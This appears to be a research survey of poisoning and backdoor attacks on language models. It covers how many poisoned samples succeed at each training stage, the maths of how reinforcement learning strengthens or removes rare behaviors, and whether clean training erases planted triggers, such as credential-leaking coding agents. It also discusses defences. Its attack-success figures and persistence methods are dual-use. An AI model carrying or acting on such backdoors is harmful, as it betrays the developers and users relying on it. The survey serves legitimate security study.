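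For DPO, Nika and colleagues also proved a minimum number of pairs that an attacker must add. They conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target policy moves away from the starting model. The experiments in which DPO was easier to poison planted a triggered behavior and left the rest of the policy alone, so they don't contradict this conclusion. The minimum is of little use for large datasets because its formula subtracts the number of clean pairs. With 42,500 clean pairs and $\lambda = 1$, the minimum is above zero only if the parameters of the two policies are more than about 109 units apart.

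### The attacks side by side

The table lists the number of poisoned samples and their share of the data for each main result. Shares are fractions of the samples in the relevant training stage, except in pretraining, where they are fractions of the tokens.

| Attack | Data controlled | Count | Share | Model size | Outcome with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Documents | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | 0.6B to 13B | Gibberish at every size |
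| Souly and colleagues, supervised | Prompts and answers | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% | Undisclosed (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Switch to German in over 80% of answers |
| Guo and colleagues, supervised | Prompts and answers | 50 | 100% | 3B | 67.4% success |
| Guo and colleagues, verifiable reward, poison only | Prompts with reference answers | 200 | 100% | 3B | 68.9% success |
| Guo and colleagues, verifiable reward, mixed data | Prompts with reference answers | 200 | 1.5% to 2.4% | 3B to 14B | 60% to 76% success |
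| Rando and Tramèr, reward model only | Prompts and preference labels | 212 | 0.5% | 7B and 13B | Harmful answer scores higher in 55% to 58% of pairs |
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | Prompts and preference labels | 2,100 | 5% | 7B and 13B | General jailbreak appears |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | Prompts and preference labels | 850 | 2% | 1.7B | 100% success |
| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO after clean supervised training | Prompts and preference labels | 2,100 | 5% | 1.7B | Success near zero |
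| Fu and colleagues, DPO | Prompts and preference labels | 3,100 | 5% | 0.5B to 14B | Helpfulness falls by 21% to 58% |

Many of these rows can't be compared. The pretraining attack used 250 whole documents and only had to make the model produce gibberish, so that number is little help in estimating how many preference labels a jailbreak would take. Guo and colleagues counted a success if any of eight answers was harmful, which raises their percentages. Rando and Tramèr measured rankings in one row and the harmfulness scores of answers in the other, and did not report an attack success rate. Fu and colleagues reported a drop in a quality score.

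The two rows from Sanderson and colleagues are the most directly comparable because they share a model, a preference dataset and a test. The two 3B rows from Guo and colleagues share a model and a test but differ in trigger and learning rate.

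## When reinforcement learning strengthens a rare behavior and when it removes it

The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs depends partly on how often the model already shows the unwanted behavior. Reinforcement learning can make a rare behavior common or even rarer, depending on whether it earns more reward than the model's other responses, the same, or less. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the training prompts, the planted behavior never earns a reward and can change only as a side effect of training on other prompts.

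A behavior can be rare across all prompts and still be nearly certain when the trigger is present, so each probability below is for one kind of prompt, such as prompts that contain the trigger.

### What the ideal policy would do

Suppose that a model shows a behavior with probability $p_0$ before training and $p$ afterward, and that completions with the behavior earn $g$ more reward than the others. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy is the one that maximizes

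$$p\,g - \beta\left[p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right].$$

The first term is the extra reward and the second is the cost of moving away from the starting model. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{g/\beta}.$$

Ideal training therefore multiplies the odds of the behavior by $e^{g/\beta}$. The table shows the result when $\beta = 0.1$ and the behavior starts at a probability of 0.001.

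| Reward gap $g$ | Change in the odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 22,026 | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | × 148 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | × 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0 | none | 0.1% |
| −0.1 | ÷ 2.7 | 0.04% |
| −1 | ÷ 22,026 | 0.0000045% |

A weaker penalty makes the outcome more extreme. *DeepSeekMath* uses $\beta = 0.04$, and at that value a gap of 0.5 would raise the behavior to 99.6%.

The derivation assumes that all completions with the behavior earn the same reward, and that all completions without it do too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) drops this assumption and proves that a behavior becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's completions. Without the assumption, training multiplies the odds of the behavior by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over completions with the behavior, divided by the average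 over those without it.

When the penalty is strong, comparing average rewards is enough to predict whether a behavior becomes more or less likely, but when it is weak, a few very high rewards can determine the outcome. Suppose a behavior earns a reward of 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, while the alternatives always earn 0.3. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the behavior fall by 13%. With $\beta = 0.1$, they increase about 110-fold, even though its average reward is lower.

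Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then generated several answers with a language model and selected the one a reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. They did not study backdoors, and this test selected among finished answers instead of training on them, so it supports the predicted direction of the effect but not its size.

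For a backdoor, the covariance must be positive on prompts with the trigger and zero or negative on prompts without it. If it were positive on both, the behavior would spread to ordinary prompts.

### Equal rewards

If a behavior earns the same reward as its alternatives, the ideal policy shows it as often as the starting model did. Cho and colleagues' result on safety and ordinary math problems is an example.

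Actual training is noisier because completions with the behavior may happen to score higher or lower than the others in any one group. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, observed such fluctuations in the internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 GRPO updates on math problems. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker. Five features almost unrelated to the reward stayed near their starting levels overall, though some changed temporarily.

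Random rewards are a harder test because on average they favor no behavior over any other. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes that on a narrow set of prompts, even random rewards can reinforce answers the model already gives with high probability, which would make rare answers rarer. The effect also depends on the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of the same model responded differently to training on identical completions with identical random rewards. A rare behavior may therefore become more or less common without any difference in reward, and the odds formula can't predict which.

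### The behavior has to appear first

When a behavior does earn more, the formula can still be far too optimistic for the attacker, because it describes a finished optimization. Along the way, the model has to produce the behavior before a reward can strengthen it. The chance that a behavior of probability $p$ appears at least once in a group of $G$ completions is

$$1 - (1-p)^G.$$

With groups of eight, the chance that a group contains the behavior at least once is 7.7% if the behavior has probability 0.01 and 0.8% if it has probability 0.001. In the second case, more than 99% of groups contain no example to reinforce, although the ideal policy in the table above would produce the behavior 95.7% of the time.

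Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much this matters. They trained small language models from scratch on text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes fails by chance. Occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after the key has failed twice, switching to the hammer is the better choice. They varied how often the original training games showed the switch at this point, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000, and then trained the models with GRPO.

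The model learned the switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups when it appeared in 1 of 23 game decisions, but in none of 90 runs when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, the already low probability of choosing the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half, although the hammer was the better choice. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that training kept rewarding the key, which usually worked.

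The number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, estimated from the starting model, predicted which runs would learn the switch. Runs with about 10 such groups over the whole run had a one-in-ten chance of learning it, those with 35 had an even chance, and those with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

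Runs with smaller groups succeeded more often because a second success in the same group added little. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Repeating the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10, but it also meant eight times as many attempts.

A rough count helps explain why poisoned prompts can work. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, five passes over 200 prompts produced 1,000 groups of eight completions. If the model complied with probability 0.001 on each attempt, about 8 of these groups would contain a harmful completion. The unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B complied much more often. When shown the trigger, it gave at least one harmful answer in eight attempts on 23.5% of test prompts. At that rate, about 235 of the 1,000 groups would contain a harmful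 completion, although a completion must also solve the problem to earn the reward.

These numbers are only loosely comparable with the threshold of 35, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found in one puzzle world, using models with at most 85 million parameters and no backdoors. The reward can also matter, since partial credit may have helped Khursheed and colleagues plant a behavior that their model had not shown in testing.

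Chance plays a large part near the threshold. Of 210 runs in the puzzle world, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine obstacles, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 fell in between. Two runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes. This is a reason to be cautious about backdoor results from a single training run, including the clearest result from Khursheed and colleagues.

### Rare tokens and rare completions

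Reinforcement learning also tends to strengthen options that were already likely in larger models. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with verifiable rewards. One used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a variant that drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability. The team measured how next-token probabilities had changed at each position in the trained models' solutions to competition math problems.

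Next-token probabilities hardly changed at more than 98% of positions with GRPO and 83% with DAPO. Where they changed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the original model's top three. Only about 5% of these most likely tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the original model under DAPO, and almost none did under GRPO.

A rare behavior can still become common, because a completion can be rare even if each of its tokens is fairly likely. If an answer requires ten particular choices and the model makes each of them half the time, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.001, but training could make it common without promoting any unlikely token. The study concerned mathematical reasoning and included no backdoors. If its findings carry over, an attacker would find it easier to train a model to give answers it can reach through plausible steps than to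 produce an arbitrary string.

### How GRPO's normalization treats rare successes

A rare success gets a large advantage under GRPO because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what this does to the update. If $k$ of $G$ completions earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is

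$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The update pushes the model toward the rewarded completions and away from the others with strength $\sigma$. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by $\sigma$, so its update has strength $\sigma^2$.

Suppose only completions with the rare behavior earn a reward. In very large groups, the share $k/G$ is close to $p$, so the expected push on the log-odds of the behavior is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $p(1-p)$ without it. At $p = 0.01$, the division makes the push about ten times larger. The next table uses the exact formula from Bay and Yearick to compare this limit with groups of eight.

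| Probability of the behavior | Very large groups, divided | Very large groups, undivided | Groups of 8, divided | Groups of 8, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.209 | 0.079 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 0.026 | 0.0087 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 0.00087 |

In groups of eight, dividing by $\sigma$ strengthens the push only about threefold, however rare the behavior is. If the behavior appears at all, it makes up at least one eighth of the group, so $\sigma$ is never below 0.33. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives similar figures for the advantage, nearly a factor of 3 for groups of eight and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

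Even the factor of 3 overstates the benefit to an attacker, because the division also strengthens ordinary training, roughly doubling the push from a problem that the model solves half the time. Relative to such a problem, the division strengthens a behavior of probability 0.01 by a factor of 5 in very large groups but only 1.4 in groups of eight. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 math problems with groups of eight, the division raised the share of the total push that came from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

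In the puzzle world, runs that used the division needed about one and a half times as many successful groups to learn the switch as runs without it. The formula may not apply there because the hammer was not the only rewarded choice, as the key usually worked too.

The division also affects where training ends up. It turns a reward gap of 1 into a gap of $1/\sigma$, which is at least 2 and changes as the behavior becomes more common. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the probability of success under GRPO follows a recursion that depends on the reference model. The odds formula with the original rewards is therefore only a rough guide to GRPO.

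### Lower rewards remove a behavior slowly once it is rare

Training lowers the probability of a behavior that earns less than its alternatives, but here too the behavior has to appear. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO with a simple model in which every completion is either good or bad. The probability $p$ of a bad completion changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,(f_{\text{good}} - f_{\text{bad}}),$$

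where $\eta$ sets the step size and $f$ is the average advantage of each kind. If good completions always earn 1 and bad ones 0, the difference in advantage is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Reducing $p$ from 0.1% to 0.01% then takes about three times as long as reducing it from 1% to 0.1%.

Small groups make a rare behavior even slower to remove. Once the behavior is rare, the number of groups of eight responses that contain it falls in proportion to its probability, so each tenfold reduction in probability takes about ten times as many updates as the one before. A real network may remove the behavior faster than this calculation suggests, because training on one prompt also affects similar prompts.

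A working backdoor would be easier to reduce if the trigger appeared in training and the reward penalized the behavior. If the backdoor worked 95% of the time, about a third of groups of eight answers would include answers both with and without the behavior, and this share would grow as the behavior declined. Khursheed and colleagues saw a similar decline on prompts without the trigger, where their scoring penalized harmful answers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't set up such a penalty for prompts that contain it.

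If the starting model already has the backdoor, the KL penalty makes it harder to remove, because the penalty also keeps the policy close to that model on triggered prompts.

### When the trigger never appears in training

If no training prompt contains the trigger, neither the reward nor the KL penalty acts on the triggered behavior directly. It can still change, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Soubki and colleagues derived an exact expression for such changes. Take completions of triggered prompts from the model before an update, and let $s$ be 1 for those that show the behavior and 0 for the others. Let $\omega$ be the probability of a completion after the update divided by its probability before. The share of completions with the behavior then changes by

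$$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how traits spread under natural selection. Suppose a model answers 95% of triggered prompts harmfully and refuses the rest. If an update on other prompts also makes these refusals 20% more likely, they rise to 6% and the harmful share falls to 94%. If the update affects harmful and harmless answers equally, the share stays the same. If no completion shows a behavior, its share stays at zero. The equation accounts for changes between two checkpoints, so it can't forecast what a planned training run will do to a backdoor.

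Soubki and colleagues also tested how a behavior spreads when the reward does not target it. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, using prompts that included an answer suggested by another person, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow them, and in the test it followed almost every wrong one. When they were right only 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no influence by the end of training.

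Soubki and colleagues also trained a model without suggestions, which resembles training without the trigger. This model did not learn to follow wrong suggestions either. But the experiment included no planted backdoor, and it didn't test whether training without a trigger can weaken a behavior that is already strong. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

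*Sparse but Critical* reports that supervised fine-tuning changed a model's predictions at far more positions than DAPO, which trains with verifiable rewards. Training with verifiable rewards might therefore disturb a dormant backdoor less than supervised training does. But the team measured these changes on math and science problems similar to the training problems, and either method could change predictions more or less on a prompt that contains a secret trigger.

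### Why labels, prompts and trajectories differ in difficulty

An attacker needs the behavior to earn more reward than its alternatives, and needs enough completions that show it. Someone who submits complete trajectories can meet the second requirement without any help from the model. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, show why such completions can have a large effect. If a trainer uses completions from another source without correcting for their origin, training in effect multiplies each reward by

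$$\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

where $q$ is the probability of the completion under the other source and $\pi$ is its probability under the trainer's model.

In Kim and Barke's example, two correct answers both earn a reward of 1. The first has a probability of 0.01 under the model and 0.10 under the other source, so its effective reward is 10. The second has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02, so its effective reward is only 0.5. An attacker who keeps submitting a correct answer that the model almost never gives therefore has its reward multiplied by a large factor.

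An attacker who supplies only prompts has to rely on the model's own completions, but can choose prompts where the model sometimes complies and where refusing earns no reward. The initial probability of complying and the reward gap between complying and refusing can then both be fairly large.

Preference labels give an attacker less influence when the developer uses PPO, because they change only the reward gap, which may remain small. A gap of 0.1 would raise a behavior's probability from 0.1% to only 0.27%, even under the ideal policy.

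Poisoning some of the supervised data raises the starting probability, and DPO removes the need for the policy to produce the behavior during training.

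## Whether later clean training removes a planted backdoor

A planted backdoor has to survive any later training. Many developers start from a model that somebody else trained, and most models go through several training stages before release. A backdoor's persistence is the attack success rate that remains after further training on clean data. If clean training lowers that rate from 80% to 20%, it has removed most of the backdoor, but the trigger still works one time in five.

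Whether a backdoor survives depends on the kind of clean training. Safety training rewards a model for helpful and harmless answers, task training rewards it for solving problems such as repairing a program, and further supervised training has it imitate new clean examples. Results vary even within supervised training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes ranging from complete erasure to full persistence when backdoored agents are fine-tuned further.

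### Safety training: Sleeper Agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues carried out the best-known early test in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They used supervised training to make language models write vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned a certain year and secure code otherwise. They then trained the models with PPO, using a reward model that scored how helpful, honest and harmless each answer was.

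The backdoor remained active and was most persistent in the largest models. In one configuration, the trigger produced slightly more vulnerable code after PPO than before. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger and colleagues suggested the increase might have come from random variation or an improvement in the model's general coding ability.

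Supervised safety training and adversarial training also did not reliably remove the backdoors. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that produce bad behavior and train the model against that behavior. Adversarial training may instead have taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely.

These results are from 2024 and concern models that write text or code on request. Newer experiments use agents that run commands, and most reward the agents for completing tasks instead of for giving harmless answers.

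### Supervised training weakens a backdoor in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues studied the case where a developer downloads a backdoored model and turns it into a programming agent. They planted the backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models through supervised training. The trigger, a marker in a code comment, made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. Each poisoned example had a counterpart without the trigger, in which the agent carried on with its work.

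The researchers then trained the models as an honest developer would. The supervised stage ran for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successfully completed programming tasks. The reinforcement-learning stage ran for 150 steps of GRPO on 1,600 other tasks. A solution that fixed the problem earned a reward of 1, and a failed one earned partial credit if it resembled the correct solution.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 100 test cases where the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, and the share of 300 ordinary programming tasks that each agent solved.

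| Measure | 3B model | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success after planting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success after clean supervised training | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| Attack success after GRPO | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| Tasks solved after clean supervised training | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Tasks solved after GRPO | 6.7% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

Supervised training removed most of the backdoor, and GRPO left the rest almost unchanged. Throughout the GRPO stage, the agents never carried out the attack in any of the 100 test cases without the trigger.

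The supervised result may seem odd, since the developer's data did not contain the trigger. Zhan and colleagues explain it through the gradients, which give the direction in which a loss increases fastest. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the model's loss on triggered examples with the malicious command as the target, so that a low loss means a strong backdoor. One small update on clean data changes this loss by approximately

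$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \approx -\eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the two $G$ terms are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the clean update weakens the backdoor. In all three models, the product was negative when Zhan and colleagues measured it on clean data similar to the developer's. The formula describes a single small step, however, and attack success went up and down during training instead of falling steadily.

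More supervised training can reduce the backdoor further. In the 7B model, another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered attack success only from 20% to 17%. Two further runs started from near the end of that one. Attack success stayed at 16% through 800 updates on the same data, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records.

New data may therefore work better than repeating the same data, but the comparison does not isolate that effect because the run on new data was almost four times as long and used records of failed attempts at the tasks. Zhan and colleagues also did not show that the model was still useful afterwards.

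A developer can't count on the same reduction with every downloaded model, because an attacker can prepare a model before release so that more of the backdoor survives. In the 7B model, this preparation raised the share that survived supervised training from 20% to 74%.

The experiment also does not compare supervised training and reinforcement learning on equal terms. The supervised stage had 20 times as many updates and a learning rate 100 times higher, so it could change the model far more. The backdoors in the 3B and 30B models survived GRPO, but GRPO had little visible effect on anything else in those models and did not increase the number of tasks they solved.

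Another weakness of the 30B result is that planting the backdoor reduced the share of tasks the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, so the model failed the requirement of normal clean performance before the developer's training began.

### Whether GRPO strengthened what was left

Zhan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning sometimes increased attack success. The two largest increases in their main experiment occurred when the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the agent's work. Success rose from 6% to 12% in the ordinary 30B model, and from 34% to 42% in the 7B model they had prepared to make the backdoor persist.

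Each rate comes from only 100 test cases. For the first increase, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{100} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100}} \approx 0.040.$$

The increase of 6 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven. The increase of 8 points in the other model is about 1.2 standard errors. These were the largest changes among twelve comparisons. Success rose in five, fell in three and stayed the same in four, with an average increase of 1.25 points across all twelve.

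This calculation treats the test cases before and after GRPO as two independent samples, although they were the same 100 cases. A case-by-case comparison could be more conclusive. If the 30B model gained six successes and lost none, for example, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. The totals don't show how many cases changed in each direction.

The same calculation applies to the models that seemed unchanged. Two measurements of 20% are compatible with a true increase or decrease of up to about 11 points, so GRPO could have removed half of the remaining backdoor in the 7B model without the test detecting it.

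An earlier version of the experiment gives better evidence that success increased after GRPO, but the increase did not recur when Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with strictly separate data. In the earlier version, some examples appeared in more than one part of the experiment. Success in the ordinary 7B model, with the trigger at the earliest point, rose from 51% to 70%, or about 2.8 standard errors. With separate data, it was 2% both before and after GRPO. Standard errors based on test cases leave out the variation between training runs. Zhan and colleagues describe the cause and reproducibility of the increases as unresolved.

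### A backdoor planted in pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through more training stages. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned to make the models run an attacker's script when the trigger appeared. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through clean supervised training, DPO on safety preferences and GRPO on 200 command-line tasks.

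Hu and colleagues tested two triggers separately. One was a family of ordinary file paths containing a company's name, and the other was a rare string of characters. In the main results, a test prompt counts as a success if the agent gives the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

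Counting this way can make a weak backdoor look strong. If tries are independent, a command that appears in 2% of tries would count as a success on 48% of prompts. The next table gives both measures for the 4B agent, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and measure | After supervised training | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least one of 32 tries | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
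| File path, each try | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one of 32 tries | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, each try | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

With the file-path trigger, the finished agent gave the malicious command about half the time, rather than 93%. With the rare string, it gave the command in only 1.8% of tries, and these successes were concentrated on certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% rate, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, the command appeared in about 17% of tries.

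DPO and GRPO had little effect on the file-path backdoor in the 4B model. GRPO seems to have weakened the rare-string backdoor slightly, since the highest and lowest results among the three runs both fell. But the runs differed widely, with success rates after GRPO (at least one success in 32 tries) ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

The backdoor survived GRPO here, in a more demanding test than the one in the study by Zhan and colleagues. The learning rate was 40 times higher, and the training greatly improved the agents' accuracy on ordinary command-line tasks, so it clearly changed the model.

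Clean supervised training had the opposite effect from the one Zhan and colleagues observed. It raised the file-path trigger's average success rate in the 4B model from 30.2% to 92.0% of prompts. Hu and colleagues explain that a model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Supervised training taught the model that format, which enabled it to act on the association from pretraining. A low success rate at one stage can therefore mean that the model cannot yet carry out the planted behavior, not that the backdoor is weak.

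Larger models had stronger backdoors. After GRPO, the file-path trigger worked in at least one of 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. This resembles the effect of size in *Sleeper Agents*, but most of the difference was already present after supervised training (14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%). The larger models may have learned the association better. Showing that they also retained it better would require an experiment that starts with equally strong backdoors in models of different sizes.

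### High success rates and better task performance

Boisvert and colleagues originally used only supervised training in their work on poisoned agent data, but a revised version of their paper adds a test with reinforcement learning. They took the shop agent they had backdoored with 5% poisoned data and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. None contained the trigger, and the reward depended only on task completion.

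In *Kerkoporta*, by Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), the attacker plants a backdoor in a coding agent through supervised training, which makes the agent worse at ordinary work. The attacker then repairs this damage with a short run of reinforcement learning (GRPO) on programming tasks before publishing the model.

| Agent | Attack success before GRPO | Attack success after GRPO | Task score before | Task score after |
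|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, 7B shop agent | 99.7% | 99.6% | 35.4% | 45.3% |
| Syros and colleagues, 4B coding agent | 94.8% | 96.2% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9B coding agent | 84.1% | 83.8% | 35.8% | 36.5% |

(The task scores come from different benchmarks for the shop agent and the coding agents, so they are comparable only within a row.)

Clean training made the shop agent and the 4B coding agent much better at their tasks but hardly changed their backdoors. The 4B agent ended up scoring higher than the 31.0% it had scored on the same test before Syros and colleagues planted the backdoor. The 9B agent, which had originally scored 40.9%, recovered less. On a second benchmark, its score recovered only if the tasks on which it ran out of time are excluded.

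The KL penalty can't explain this persistence, because Syros and colleagues set it to zero so that the agent could move away from its damaged state. However, they trained the 4B agent for only 12 steps and the 9B agent for only 22. An attacker who runs this stage could also add a reward for keeping the backdoor active, which an honest developer would not do.

A success rate close to 100% is a poor measure of whether training strengthened or weakened a backdoor. The shop agent's rate could not rise by more than 0.3 points. If the backdoor weakened, the rate might barely fall, because the agent could still leak data in almost every test. Measuring the probability that the agent assigns to the malicious action would reveal such changes earlier.

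Boisvert and colleagues also took models whose original training data was up to half poisoned and gave them further supervised training on thousands of clean examples. Attack success was still above 90% for the shop agent and 100% for the web agent. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, saw attack success fall from 100% to 20% or less.

The amount of clean training may explain part of the difference. The shop agent received at most 5,000 clean examples, while the coding agents processed 24,000 over repeated passes through their data. The shop agent's clean examples were also mostly general tool-use exercises that had little in common with its work. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, though, because the web agent's clean examples came from the same collection as its poisoned ones.

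### Survival without reinforcement

The backdoors survived in these task-training experiments, but the training tasks did not contain the trigger, so the backdoors were never rewarded or penalized. The results are therefore evidence that task training often fails to remove a backdoor, and much weaker evidence that it amplifies one.

Attack success can increase slightly without the model becoming more sensitive to the trigger. Zhan and colleagues count a success only if the agent issues a correctly formed command, so an agent could score higher just by learning to write commands more reliably. Hubinger and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the slight increase in vulnerable code.

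To test whether reinforcement learning amplifies an existing backdoor, researchers would have to include the trigger in some training tasks. They could then compare runs that reward the planted behavior more than, as much as, or less than normal behavior.

Clean training can remove a backdoor if it teaches the opposite behavior on similar prompts. Sanderson and colleagues largely suppressed their jailbreak backdoor with a clean DPO stage that favored safer answers to the same kinds of harmful request. Hu and colleagues used DPO on preferences from the same Anthropic collection, but it had almost no effect on their backdoor, whose trigger appeared in harmless requests for command-line help. Training an agent to refuse harmful requests would probably do little to change how it answers harmless ones. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

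### Backdoors planted by reinforcement learning

All of these backdoors entered the model through supervised training or pretraining. None of the studies cited here plants a backdoor through reinforcement learning and then follows it through later clean training. Sanderson and colleagues come closest, but they planted their backdoor through DPO, and they also poisoned the reward model used in the PPO stage it survived.

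Research on game-playing and control agents does not answer this question either. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* presents TrojanentRL, a backdoor that survives when a developer retrains the whole model. But the attack works through a flawed component of the training system, so retraining with that component is not clean training. The result therefore does not indicate how well a backdoor in the model's parameters would survive clean training.

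A backdoor planted through rewards could be easier or harder to remove than one planted through supervised training. The poisoned math problems of Guo and colleagues strengthened a tendency to comply that the model already had, and ordinary safety training acts directly on that tendency, which might make removal easier. But their backdoor also carried over to unfamiliar harmful tasks better than a supervised one did, so clean training on a narrow set of requests might leave it active on other requests.

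Researchers could test this by giving a model with such a backdoor each of the three kinds of clean training and measuring its response to the trigger before and after. They would also need to put an unpoisoned model through the same training, because Guo and colleagues' trigger has some effect even without poisoning. If clean training lowered the poisoned model's rate of response to the trigger to that of the unpoisoned model, it would have removed the whole effect of the poisoning, even though the trigger still worked on some prompts.

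## Detecting poisoned data and backdoored models

Clean training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so developers also need ways to detect one. They can check data before using it, check completions that outsiders submit during training, or examine the finished model. Checking the data can keep poisoned examples out of training altogether, but it can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

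### Incoming data

The simplest filter for preference data would remove every harmful prompt. It would stop Rando and Tramèr's attack, but it would also remove the safety data, which consists largely of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The developer therefore has to look for wrong labels instead, but honest annotators produce many of those too.

Wang and colleagues tried a filter of this kind against their own attack, which swaps labels to make answers longer. They removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss, those whose labels the reward model contradicts most strongly, and trained again. This weakened the attack but made a larger share of the answers harmful. Unpoisoned pairs that teach something unusual also have a high loss, so the filter probably removed some of the safety data along with the poisoned pairs.

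Developers could instead check the labels with a reward model trained on trusted data. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the unpoisoned 7B reward model ranked 73% of triggered pairs correctly, so it would contradict about 73% of swapped labels, along with about 25% of unpoisoned ones. If 5% of the dataset were poisoned, removing every pair whose label the model contradicted would lower the poisoning rate to just under 2%, below the level at which the PPO attack worked. It would also remove about 10,000 unpoisoned pairs, or a quarter of the dataset. This is only a calculation, and nobody seems to have tested this kind of filtering against that attack.

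The same check would do worse against the attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues, which added new pairs that favor praise or criticism of a chosen name. On the Reddit data, their clean reward model agreed with 72.6% of ordinary labels. It agreed with 79.9% of the most common kind of poisoned pair, in which a planted answer is preferred to one that Reddit users had rated lower. The planted answers closely resembled good ones, so it was reasonable to prefer them to a poor answer. A filter that removed pairs whose labels the clean model disagreed with would therefore discard a larger share of the honest pairs than of these poisoned ones.

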